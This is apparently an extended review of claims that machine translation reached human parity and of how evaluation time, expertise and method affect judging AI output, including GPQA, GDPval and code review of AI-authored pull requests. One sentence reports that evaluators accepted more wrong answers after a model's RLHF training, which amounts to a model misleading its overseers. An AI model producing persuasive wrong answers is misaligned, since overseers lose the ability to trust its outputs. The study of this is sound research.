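The top two scores did not differ significantly, so Microsoft's system met the definition of parity. But Sogou's score did not differ significantly from that of WMT's human translation, so Sogou's system met it too. Hassan and colleagues ordered a new human translation because they knew WMT's contained errors. Under this definition, though, parity still depends on which human translation a developer chooses.

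Hassan and colleagues did not claim that their system was free of errors or that the result would hold for other languages and subjects. They also published the translations and the individual scores, which let other researchers check the parity claim.

### Why a tie may mean a weak test

A tie between machine and human translations may only mean that the test was too weak to detect a real difference (a Type II error). Microsoft's definition of human parity doesn't rule this out, so a weaker test makes the definition easier to meet.

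The evaluation could detect large differences: it scored Microsoft's best system about 15 points above Google Translate. Its results for smaller differences were less consistent. The corrected Google output tied with the professional translation in the second and third rounds on the same sentences, but scored significantly lower than the professional translation when Hassan and colleagues pooled all three rounds. Either the separate rounds had missed a real difference, or pooling had created a false one by treating repeated scores for the same sentences as independent evidence.

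*Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) found that the main result was based on very few sentences. Excluding quality checks, each system had about 1,629 scores, but these covered only 181 different sentences, each scored nine times. Repeated scoring gives a more precise score for each sentence, but doesn't measure how the system handles others.

Only 92 of the 181 sentences were originally Chinese. On those, the human translation scored higher than Microsoft's best system about 55% of the time. A sign test checks whether one side wins more often than chance would explain. If 55% is the true rate, the test would find a significant difference in a sample of 92 sentences only about 16% of the time. Raising that probability to 80%, the usual target and the one Graham and colleagues adopt, would take about 780 sentences.

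### Source texts that were already translations

WMT used the same test set for translation in both directions to save money. Only about half of its 2,001 Chinese sentences were originally written in Chinese. The organisers had produced the rest by translating English news, so Microsoft's system and the human translators were translating these sentences back into English.

Graham and colleagues separated Microsoft's published scores by the language in which each sentence was first written:

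| Original language | Professional translation | Microsoft's best system |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese (92 sentences) | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| English (89 sentences) | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Both | 68.5 | 69.0 |

The overall tie is therefore the average of a human lead on text originally written in Chinese and a machine lead on text translated into Chinese from English. The result for original Chinese text is the better guide to practical use, because people rarely need to translate the Chinese version of an English article back into English.

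Toral, Castilho and colleagues, one of the two groups that responded in August 2018, had already found this pattern in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018). They fitted a statistical model to Microsoft's scores and estimated that the human translations led by about five points out of 100 on sentences originally written in Chinese. This lead was just short of statistical significance when the model included all the sentences, but significant when it included only those originally written in Chinese.

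Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit than original writing, which should make it easier for a machine to translate. To check whether the translated sentences were simpler, Toral and colleagues divided the number of different words in each half of the test set by the total number of words in that half. The ratio was 13% higher for the sentences originally written in Chinese, so their vocabulary was more varied.

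Some of the human translations were also poor. One English sentence, about a loft in Los Angeles getting "a cozy makeover", had been translated clumsily into Chinese. Microsoft's human translator turned it back into English as "a comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design", which doesn't mention a loft. Microsoft's system kept the loft, and both professional translators who compared the two versions preferred the machine's. Toral and colleagues suspect that an inexperienced translator did the work, or that someone lightly corrected a machine's output.

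Translated source texts had caused less trouble when WMT was comparing machines with one another. Graham and colleagues examined the 2017 and 2018 competitions and found that nearly every system scored higher on translated source texts, by an average of 1.65 points for Russian to English and 18.04 for English to Latvian. Because nearly all the systems benefited, their ranking usually changed little. Human translators did not benefit as much, so the flaw became much more serious once researchers compared machines with people.

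### Errors that single sentences hide

One article in the test set names a Hong Kong festival in two consecutive sentences, using the same Chinese name each time. The human translator wrote "2016 Ullam Cultural Festival" in both, but Microsoft's system wrote "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the first and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the second. Anyone who reads both sentences can see that something is wrong, but a rater who sees only the second might accept "Python" as the festival's name unless they recognize the Chinese term.

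Even a rater who knows Chinese can't always spot an error from the sentence alone. In an article about Zhang Binbin, a female Olympic shooter, the system wrote "his family" where the Chinese has no pronoun, so a rater has to learn from elsewhere in the article that Zhang is a woman.

Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep names and pronouns consistent. The crowd workers also judged each sentence separately, so they were unlikely to notice the resulting errors.

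In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested whether professional translators judged translations differently when they saw whole articles instead of isolated sentences. The translators compared Microsoft's human and machine translations of texts originally written in Chinese. One group saw the Chinese and judged adequacy, meaning how well each translation expressed the original. Another group judged fluency from the English alone.

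| | Chose machine | Tie | Chose human | Significant preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, isolated sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% | None |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% | Human |
| Fluency, isolated sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% | Human |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% | Human |

Even professionals did not significantly prefer the human translations when they judged the adequacy of isolated sentences, so replacing the crowd workers with professionals would not have been enough to overturn Microsoft's result. The professionals also needed to see whole documents. Another weakness of the original evaluation was that Microsoft asked its crowd workers only about meaning. When the professionals judged fluency, they preferred the human translations even one sentence at a time.

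Graham and colleagues object that this experiment used as few as 55 documents and that its raters agreed poorly. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.13 to 0.32. A small sample and noisy raters make it easier to miss a real difference, so the tie on isolated sentences is weak evidence of equal quality. These flaws explain the significant preference for the human translations of whole documents less convincingly. The size of that preference is uncertain, but it is modest, since the professionals chose the machine's version of more than a third of the documents.

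### How much did the choice of raters matter?

Toral and colleagues compared expert with non-expert raters. Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology ranked Microsoft's human translation, Microsoft's machine translation and Google's translation of each sentence. They could also see the neighbouring Chinese sentences. TrueSkill, a rating method, then converted the rankings into scores, which were higher for translations that raters more often ranked above the others.

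| | Human translation | Microsoft's system | Difference significant | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 2.247 | 1.197 | Yes | 0.254 |
| Three non-experts | 1.324 | 0.940 | No | 0.13 |

The experts separated the human translation from the machine's more clearly than the non-experts did, and they agreed with each other more often, though their agreement was still low. With only five raters, one unusual person could have produced much of the gap. The groups also differed in more than training, since all three non-experts were native speakers of Chinese and one of the two experts was a native speaker of English. The non-experts were not crowd workers like Microsoft's, either. The comparison is consistent with the idea that non-experts overlook subtle errors, but it is too small to establish it.

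For the joint paper of 2020, a bilingual co-author checked 150 sentences in context without knowing who or what had translated them, and found at least one error in 118 of the machine translations and 81 of the human ones. Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft had counted errors only in their own system's output, so they could not compare them with errors in human translations. They also reported a much lower rate, with incorrect words in 7.64% of 500 sentences, while the co-author found them in 57% of the 150 machine translations. Some of that gap may come from the later sample, which contained only text originally written in Chinese, but the co-author probably also applied a stricter standard.

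Läubli and colleagues also ordered a second professional translation for the 2020 paper. Its reviser had improved the English at the expense of content, for instance by dropping the word "recently" from a sentence about meetings between two companies. Professional raters judging whole documents found Microsoft's human translation more adequate than this second one by 64% to 27%. They had preferred Microsoft's human translation to its machine translation by a smaller margin. Their ratings showed no significant difference in adequacy between the machine translation and the second human translation.

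So Microsoft's system had not matched the better of two professional translations, but it may have come close to the other in adequacy. Both human translations were clearly more fluent than the system's.

### The "super-human" results of 2019

At WMT 2018, a system that translated English into Czech scored significantly higher than the human translation. The organisers warned against treating this as proof of parity. For the 2019 competition, they stopped using translated source texts and showed raters the sentences of each document in order. When the same Czech system competed again, the human translation scored significantly higher. The human translation's lead was largest when raters scored whole documents.

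However, the 2019 competition led to three new claims. A Facebook system appeared to outperform humans when translating from English to German and to match them from English to Russian, and several systems appeared to match humans from German to English. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation at WMT 2019* (Toral, 2020) identified faults that remained in the evaluations. The raters were crowd workers and researchers, and they saw only one sentence at a time. For German to English, they also judged each translation against a human translation that was treated as the correct answer.

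Toral asked eight translators and six bilingual non-translators to compare the best machine translations with human ones. They judged about 300 sentences in each direction and could consult the whole source document. This table shows the results for translation from English, excluding ties.

| | Translators chose human, machine | Non-translators chose human, machine |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 36.9%, 34.9% | 36.7%, 42.3% |
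| English to Russian | 42.3%, 34.4% | 45.5%, 35.8% |

Both groups significantly preferred the human translations into Russian, so the claim of parity failed. For translations into German, neither group significantly preferred human or machine output, so Toral rejected the claim of super-human performance but accepted parity under Microsoft's definition.

That conclusion repeats the original mistake. When the two English-to-German translators expressed a preference, they chose the human version 222 times out of 432, or 51%. If those verdicts are treated as independent, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 56%, which is compatible with either equal quality or a modest human lead. Toral also suggests that the human translation may not have been as good as it could have been, which is another reason for caution.

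From German to English, the result depended on which of two human translations Toral compared with the machine's version. The translators saw no significant difference between the machine's version and the translation that WMT had treated as the correct answer, but they clearly preferred the other human translation to both. WMT's raters had probably marked down that better translation because its wording was further from the supposed answer than the machine's was. The only non-translator in this comparison preferred the machine's version to both human translations, and chose it over the better one by 66% to 19%.

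### Marking errors instead of giving a score

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark specific errors rather than give a single score, which doesn't show what a rater noticed. They used a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The translators read each document in full and highlighted up to five errors in each segment, usually a sentence. They gave each error a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. A major error is a real mistake in meaning or grammar, while a minor one is a small imperfection.

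Each major error adds 5 points, most minor errors add 1, and minor punctuation errors add 0.1. A segment too garbled to annotate receives 25. A sentence with one serious mistranslation, one awkward phrase and one misplaced comma would score 6.1. A system's score is the average over all segments and raters, and lower is better. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced keeping the ranking stable with separating the systems.

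They applied the method to translations from WMT 2020, with six professionals for each pair of languages and three for each segment. They also asked crowd workers and a separate group of professionals to score the same translations from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the methods produced very different rankings. These are the ranks of two human translations and three of the eight machine systems:

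| | WMT 2020 crowd | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation A | Not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human translation B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

WMT's crowd workers ranked human translation B last of nine, while both groups of professionals ranked it second of ten. WMT's ranking was negatively correlated with the ranking from error annotation. WMT's raters had compared the English with another human translation instead of the Chinese source, so their inexperience wasn't the only problem. A fairer comparison is between the crowd workers and professionals who used the 0–6 scale, because both groups saw the source text and the surrounding document. Their rankings still differed greatly, although the crowd workers gave only one score per segment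 and the professionals gave three.

Professionals using the simple scale reached almost the same ranking as those marking errors, so having professional raters probably mattered more than the annotation method. Marking errors still has an advantage, because other people can check a highlighted mistranslation against the source, whereas expert writers who prefer human fiction may simply share a taste. Mistranslations accounted for most of the major errors, and in Chinese-to-English translation, machines received nearly twice as many error points for them as humans did. Annotators' strictness differed from the average by up to about 30%, but this largely cancelled out because each annotator judged all ten translations of the same documents.

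From English to German, the human translations averaged 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41 error points, and the best machine system averaged 2.02. Linguists had reworded the 1.41-point translation as much as possible, and WMT's raters had ranked it last of ten. The texts and systems differed from those of 2019, so this result doesn't overturn the German parity that Toral accepted, but it is a reason to suspect that a more sensitive evaluation would have found a human lead in 2019 too.

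### What people could have noticed in March 2018

Several warning signs were already visible when Microsoft claimed parity. Anyone with the scores could separate the sentences by original language and see that the human translations scored higher on text originally written in Chinese. The tie between Sogou's system and WMT's human translation showed how easily a system could meet the definition of parity. In all 11 languages it covered, a 2017 study by Castilho and colleagues had found that crowd workers were more accepting of machine translations than professionals were. Toral and colleagues cited this study the following year.

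Agreement between raters was less useful as a warning. Hassan and colleagues didn't report it, and the low agreement in later studies doesn't show which translation was better. The decisive evidence came from professionals who read whole documents. Läubli and colleagues paid each of them an average of $188.75 in 2018, so Microsoft could have run the same comparison before announcing its result.

The first corrections took only five months because Microsoft had published its data and human translations of the same texts existed for comparison. Changing the standard method took longer. WMT dropped translated source texts and added some context in 2019, but it still relied on crowd workers for Chinese to English in 2020, two years after Toral and colleagues had recommended professional translators. Freitag and colleagues released their error annotations by professional translators in April 2021,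 three years after the original claim. They estimated that reliably ranking Chinese-to-English systems with their method would take about 3,720 annotated segments per system.

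## Can evaluators still rank the best translation systems?

Since 2024, careful evaluations have often rated machines as good as professional translators or better, unlike most reassessments between 2018 and 2021. Evaluators also have more trouble telling the best systems apart.

### Human translations lose first place

WMT enters human translations in its competitions alongside machine translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compiles the ranks of the human translations in the competitions that used MQM, a method in which annotators mark individual errors.

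| Year | Languages | Rank of human translation | Its segments with a marked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German (two translations) | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
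| 2024 | English to German (two translations) | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

Human translations came first for five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of the three in 2024. Some of this change may come from the choice of languages and translators, since English to German is the only pair that appears in all three years. Of the three human translations in 2024, the Spanish one had errors in the smallest share of segments, but it ranked only eighth because the machines made so few errors. The best system averaged 0.12 error points per segment, or about one minor error in every eight segments.

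A translation can lose first place without being clearly worse than the winner. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) tested whether the differences were statistically significant for two of the 2024 language pairs. No system was significantly better than the human translation from Japanese to Chinese, or than the better of the two human translations from English to German. The other German human translation lost to two of its 18 competitors.

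Two evaluations of the Spanish translations at WMT 2024 ranked the human translation very differently. The competition used Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler method than MQM, for most languages. An ESA evaluator highlights errors, marks each as minor or major, then scores the segment from 0 to 100. The human translation ranked first under ESA, significantly ahead of all 13 systems, but eighth under MQM. The two campaigns were separate, so the method may not be the only reason for the difference.

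### The case for harder texts

Evaluators in 2024 spent an average of 22 seconds per segment, and most of their scores were close to 100. From English to Chinese, the top seven entries, including the human translation, scored between 88.9 and 89.6. WMT checked that evaluators were paying attention by inserting random text into some translations, and 96% of the damaged segments received lower scores than the originals. But noticing random text takes little skill, so this check doesn't show that evaluators can rank the best systems.

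The organisers responded by choosing harder texts. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used a model to predict how difficult each document would be for machines to translate. They discarded garbled texts and kept the most difficult news articles, speech transcripts and social media posts. They then had people evaluate the half of these texts that the systems had translated most differently, because comparing nearly identical translations does little to show which system is better.

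The scores of the best seven English-to-Chinese entries now spanned 4.4 points instead of 0.7, although the systems and evaluators had changed along with the texts. The human translation came 11th. Human translations were in the top group, meaning that evaluators could not clearly separate them from the best entry, for six of 15 language pairs. In the 2024 rankings, they were in it for eight of 11 (the organisers' summary says seven). Choosing texts that are hard for machines should, if anything, have favoured the human translators. They still led clearly in some languages, such as Icelandic, where the human translation scored 87.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, scored 77.6.

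A wider spread doesn't prove that the evaluators judged well. All the evaluators for a language scored the same segments, and for English to Chinese the correlation between their scores was only 0.23. With about 400 judgments per system, averaging removes much of that noise. For Egyptian Arabic the correlation was 0.96, but the differences were easy to see. Many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and several scored close to zero.

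The Serbian results show that rankings still depend on who does the evaluating. A translation researcher re-examined 40 documents and found that the official evaluators had left obviously wrong words unmarked and marked some correct passages as errors. They had also penalised translations for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, but inconsistently, with scores ranging from 10 to 90. In the researcher's own evaluation, Gemini was still clearly better than the human translation, which was officially sixth but which the researcher found comparable to the two systems ranked just below Gemini. This was one person's review, but agreement between the official evaluators did not reveal these problems, as it was higher (0.57) than for most other languages.

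### Slower evaluators find more errors

Evaluators can also examine the same texts more closely. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin et al., 2026) re-evaluated WMT 2024's English-to-Russian translations. Thirteen professional linguists, recruited through translation tests and interviews, assessed 497 segments, each translated by a person and by the seven best systems. They used a new method called RATE, sorting errors into ten main categories, rating each error's severity from 1 to 5, and scoring every segment separately for accuracy and fluency.

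A second set of in-house raters used ESA, as WMT had. They were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but they didn't need a degree or experience in translation. In the table, two translations are in different groups if their scores differ significantly.

| | WMT evaluators | In-house raters | Professional linguists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | ESA | ESA | RATE |
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
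| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Groups among eight translations, by overall score | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Groups among eight translations, by error points | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Share of the linguists' errors also marked | 21% | 52% | – |

The 34 seconds may not be specific to Russian, because Popov and colleagues credit the figure to earlier studies of ESA. WMT's report gives 23 seconds for English to Russian. The linguists took more than ten times as long as either figure. At their median pace, judging all 3,976 translated segments would take about 420 hours, compared with 38 hours at 34 seconds each.

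The linguists also marked 90% of the errors that WMT's evaluators had marked, which suggests that those evaluators mostly missed errors and seldom invented them. But the 90% is too high, because the calculation treats a segment as fully covered whenever WMT's evaluators marked nothing in it. They marked an average of 0.65 errors per segment, so this must have happened often.

All three groups nevertheless ranked the translations in a similar order. By overall score, each put GPT-4 sixth, an anonymous online service seventh and Llama 3 last. Eight translations make 28 pairs, and WMT's evaluators ordered only three differently from the linguists. The in-house raters also differed from the linguists on three, despite marking five times as many errors as WMT's evaluators. The hurried evaluators seem to have been less sensitive to differences, but there is no sign that they favoured the wrong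 systems.

Counting groups can also exaggerate how well evaluators separate systems. In the linguists' overall scores, the human translation beat the one from Dubformer, a translation company, by 0.07 points out of 100, and Unbabel's system beat Yandex's by 0.22. Eight translations in seven groups allow only one tie, so the statistical test must have treated at least one of these gaps as a real difference. This can happen because the test compares the ranks of individual scores instead of the averages, but such a small gap would hardly matter to someone choosing a system.

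### Was it time, expertise or method?

The linguists had more expertise and time than WMT's evaluators, and used a different method. Comparing only these two groups can't show which of the three differences mattered most.

The in-house raters used WMT's method but marked far more errors than WMT's raters and separated the translations into six groups instead of two, so most of the improvement doesn't require RATE. Professional expertise doesn't seem to explain it either, since WMT reports that it used professional translators. Extra time and effort seem at least as likely to explain this part of the gap as the choice of evaluators, which Popov and colleagues emphasise. The in-house raters' instructions also included more examples of errors in Russian, and they saw all eight translations of a segment together, which may have made differences easier to notice.

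The smaller gap between the in-house raters and the linguists is harder to explain because the linguists were better qualified, took more than twice as long, used RATE and earned twice as much per hour. Having the same people use each method, with and without a time limit, would separate these influences, but Popov and colleagues say they could not afford to have one group of evaluators use all the methods.

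Some of the additional marks may not be real errors. The linguists marked only 65% of the errors that the in-house raters had marked, and when three in-house raters judged the same segments, their marks overlapped by 59%. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective measure of annotation quality, so they must rely on indirect signs such as time spent and overlap between annotators.

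Five of the paper's six authors work for Yandex, whose system was among the eight translations. The linguists ranked it fifth overall, which does little to promote Yandex. But they ranked it higher for fluency (third) than for accuracy (sixth), and the paper argues that existing methods give fluency too little weight. The in-house raters' error points put Yandex third, just ahead of the human translation. Popov and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers can check the results. WMT has similar ties to industry, as two of its organisers in 2024 worked for Dubformer.

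### Ahead on accuracy, behind on fluency

The human translation ranks first, second or third, depending on how one combines the linguists' judgments. Lower is better for the last two measures in this table.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Dubformer 83.65 | Claude 3.5 82.39 | Human 80.81 |
| Fluency | Human 87.08 | Dubformer 84.08 | Yandex 82.82 |
| Average of accuracy and fluency | Human 83.94 | Dubformer 83.87 | Claude 3.5 80.60 |
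| Error points (major 5, minor 1) | Dubformer 8.21 | Claude 3.5 9.27 | Human 9.38 |
| Sum of severity ratings | Dubformer 11.25 | Human 12.15 | Claude 3.5 12.56 |

Scoring by error points favours accurate translations because errors of meaning tend to be major. The linguists marked an average of 1.56 errors of meaning per segment, with an average severity of 3.89 out of 5. They marked nearly twice as many errors of form, such as awkward phrasing and poor grammar, but gave them an average severity of 2.74. A stilted translation that preserves the meaning can therefore score better than a natural one with an occasional mistranslation.

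Only two of the seven machines beat the human translation on accuracy, and that result applies only to this particular translation. Kocmi and colleagues reported in 2024 that the Russian translation had scored low on an automatic check and that the agency had then improved it. A better translator might have beaten all seven machines on both measures.

After Microsoft claimed parity in 2018, the human translations scored higher on both accuracy and fluency in better evaluations. With the Russian translations, the human version scored higher on one of these and the machine version on the other. Whether machines have reached parity now depends on what a customer needs. A company translating a contract might reasonably choose Dubformer's output, while a publisher translating a novel might prefer the human version.

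Counting errors may miss some of a translation's strengths. In 2025, literary texts received the highest scores of any text type, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that a translation can be free of errors without capturing the author's voice. The researcher who re-examined the Serbian translations therefore also marked exceptionally idiomatic passages. These made up about 4% of the words in the human translation, but nearly 6% in the output of GemTrans, a mid-ranked system that also made many errors. The human advantage in fluency may not hold for every language or every kind of fluency.

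### Can automatic evaluation do better?

Automatic evaluators can find more errors than hurried people. Popov and colleagues tested two programs that mark errors in translations. XCOMET-XXL found 33% of the errors that the linguists had marked, and GEMBA-MQM, which uses GPT-4o, found 44%. WMT's evaluators had found 21% and the in-house raters 52%. These percentages don't account for false alarms, so a program that highlighted every word would score 100%.

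In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared four language models with human annotators on three collections of translations, including long web texts in 70 language pairs. They replaced one set of human annotations at a time with a model's and measured how much agreement changed. On some tasks, the models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. But agreement varied greatly between languages and types of text, and the researchers consider both people and models unreliable in most settings.

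A model can easily match the agreement between human annotators when they rarely agree with each other. On translations from WMT 2023, Almaghout and colleagues measured how consistently annotators identified segments without errors, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs of human annotators scored 0.10. At that score, two annotators who each marked 100 segments as error-free would have only ten of those segments in common. The segments were long, so annotators had many chances to disagree about small imperfections. One model, Qwen3.5, scored 0.15, which is higher than the human pairs but still very low.

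People were much more consistent than the models about minor errors, scoring 0.33 compared with 0.17 for the best model. This matters for ranking the best translation systems because they make few major errors and often differ mainly in minor ones.

Automatic rankings also fail when developers optimise for them. In 2024, Unbabel's system came first in WMT's automatic ranking for every language pair, but human evaluators did not always agree. Its developers had used one of WMT's automatic metrics to choose among possible translations. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT, which had been trained on similar metrics, led the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. It also did less well with human evaluators. Many metrics compare a system's output with a human translation, so mistakes in that translation can distort the ranking. Kim and colleagues found that changing the names in the human translations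 could reverse the order of up to 8 of 36 pairs of systems.

Another approach is to tell evaluators exactly what to look for. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) created the Last Translation Benchmark, which contains 3,456 items that leading systems struggle to translate. Each item has written rules describing specific mistakes. In one item, two nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses. The rule for this item lists that word as a mistake, so an evaluator who would have overlooked it can still check for it.

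Zouhar and colleagues accept an item into their benchmark only if at least eight of ten automatic translations fail and a human translation passes. The benchmark therefore can't show whether people or machines translate better in general. Its rules also cover only mistakes that a contributor has already noticed, so a translation can pass them all and still contain other errors.

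## What does the time an evaluation takes reveal?

When Popov and colleagues re-evaluated translations into Russian, their linguists took a median of 6.31 minutes per segment and found many errors that evaluators working at about 34 seconds per segment had missed. An organiser who recorded the same 34 seconds every year would have seen nothing wrong. Evaluation time is useful mainly when compared with the time evaluators need to judge soundly.

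### Time needed and time spent

In this invented example, half of the outputs are right, and evaluators judge them after different amounts of time.

| Minutes per output | Older system | Newer system | Newer system, unfamiliar subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% correct | 55% correct | 50% correct |
| 5 | 85% | 65% | 52% |
| 20 | 92% | 85% | 54% |
| 60 | 93% | 91% | 55% |

If the developer allows five minutes per output, accuracy falls from 85% to 65% when the newer system arrives, but the recorded time stays at five minutes. Evaluators would need 20 minutes to get back to 85%. In the unfamiliar subject, they don't reach 85% even in an hour, because they lack the knowledge to use the time well.

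In the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators had a three-minute limit. They accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF, but the time they spent didn't change.

Paying per output can also limit how long evaluators spend. Someone who earns $1 per output makes $12 an hour at five minutes each and $3 an hour at 20. Even evaluators who are free to continue may stop early if a wrong answer is convincing enough. Recorded time therefore rises with difficulty only when evaluators notice the difficulty and are free to spend longer on it.

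### How long do specialists and non-specialists need?

Rein and colleagues designed GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to be hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. Skilled people from outside the subject spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access, and got 34% right. People who held or were studying for a PhD in the subject got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions that they later identified as flawed.

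Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Assuming people guessed at random when they didn't know the answer, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. Having half an hour and full access to the web did not come close to making up for the non-experts' lack of training.

GPQA is an extreme case because its creators chose questions that searching wouldn't solve. The participants also answered the questions themselves rather than judging a model's answers, which might have helped them with a clear explanation or misled them with a persuasive wrong one. The results don't show how the same people would have scored after five minutes, so the benefit of the extra time is unknown.

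Specialists also need a lot of time to judge realistic work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested seven AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals supplied the tasks and their own versions of the work. For 220 of these tasks, other people in the same occupation compared the human and AI versions without being told which were human. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Graders took 109 minutes the first time they saw a task, more than a quarter of the 404 minutes that professionals reported needing to do the work.

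The graders still disagreed fairly often. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores, so if one grader chose a tie and the other had a preference, that counted as half agreement. Average agreement was 70.8%, compared with the 50% expected if both graders tossed coins. Some of the disagreement probably reflects taste, since graders also considered style and layout.

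Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that these models' work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. Lopsided verdicts would also raise the figure, as they do any raw agreement rate. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who each picked it at random 12.5% of the time would agree about 78% of the time.

Review time also determines whether using a model saves any work. If a professional reviews the model's output once and redoes the task whenever the output isn't good enough, then:

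expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task

With 109 minutes for review and 404 for the task, a model has to win more than 27% of the time to make the work faster. By this calculation, GPT-4o made professionals slower, while GPT-5, which won 39%, made them about 1.12 times as fast. Newer models would win more often, but the calculation holds only if 109 minutes is still enough for a sound verdict. If a model wins 80% of the time, the expected time is about 190 minutes with a 109-minute review, but about 331 if the remaining errors are so well hidden that review needs 250. A reviewer who still spends only 109 minutes will appear to save the other 141.

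Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Other experts re-examined the work on which GPT-5 had lost, and they rated it catastrophic in about 3% of their ratings.

### What happened to code review when output doubled?

Software companies record when each change was proposed, reviewed and accepted, so they can track evaluation over years. Developers propose changes through pull requests, which colleagues usually review before someone merges them into the shared code.

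*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. They reached the target in the tenth month, though a count of pull requests doesn't measure how much faster the developers worked.

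| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median length | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's volume of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while its pool of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. If the shares in the table cover the same periods as these totals, the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, and the number with a reviewer's written comment rose from 39 to about 65. On those figures, reviewers commented on more pull requests in total, but many more also went through without comment.

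The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals, in which a reviewer accepts a change without writing anything, roughly doubled. The steady three a month looks like a limit on how much careful review people could fit in, and the extra work seems to have gone to quick approvals and AI reviewers. However, some of the people who approved silently may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say.

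In a study of pull requests, He and colleagues had no record of how long reviewers spent reading, so they measured the time from the first human review to the final decision. This was about 20% longer for pull requests labelled as AI-authored, after controlling for author, month and size. The extra time could reflect closer reading or a longer wait for a busy colleague. These pull requests also received about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision, which He and colleagues interpret as greater engagement by reviewers.

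Company-wide times were misleading. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge, and that threshold then fell because more changes bypassed careful human review. Among pull requests with a substantive human review, the threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before volume rose.

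Whether the code got worse is less clear. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were not disproportionately likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix. The merge rate fell six points, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, but merging depends on the reviewers whose attention is in question. The researchers found no sudden drop in quality but could not rule out hidden defects. The AI reviewers may have caught much of what people no longer looked for, or the AI-authored changes may have been safer.

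The evidence from open-source projects is also mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use.

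*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in popular repositories, though maintainers can inspect a change without leaving a trace. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that pull requests written by people with AI closed faster than others, mostly without explicit review. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human code.

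These findings are compatible. The changes that people review may take more work while a growing number get no review. Averaging the effort over reviewed changes would miss the unreviewed ones.

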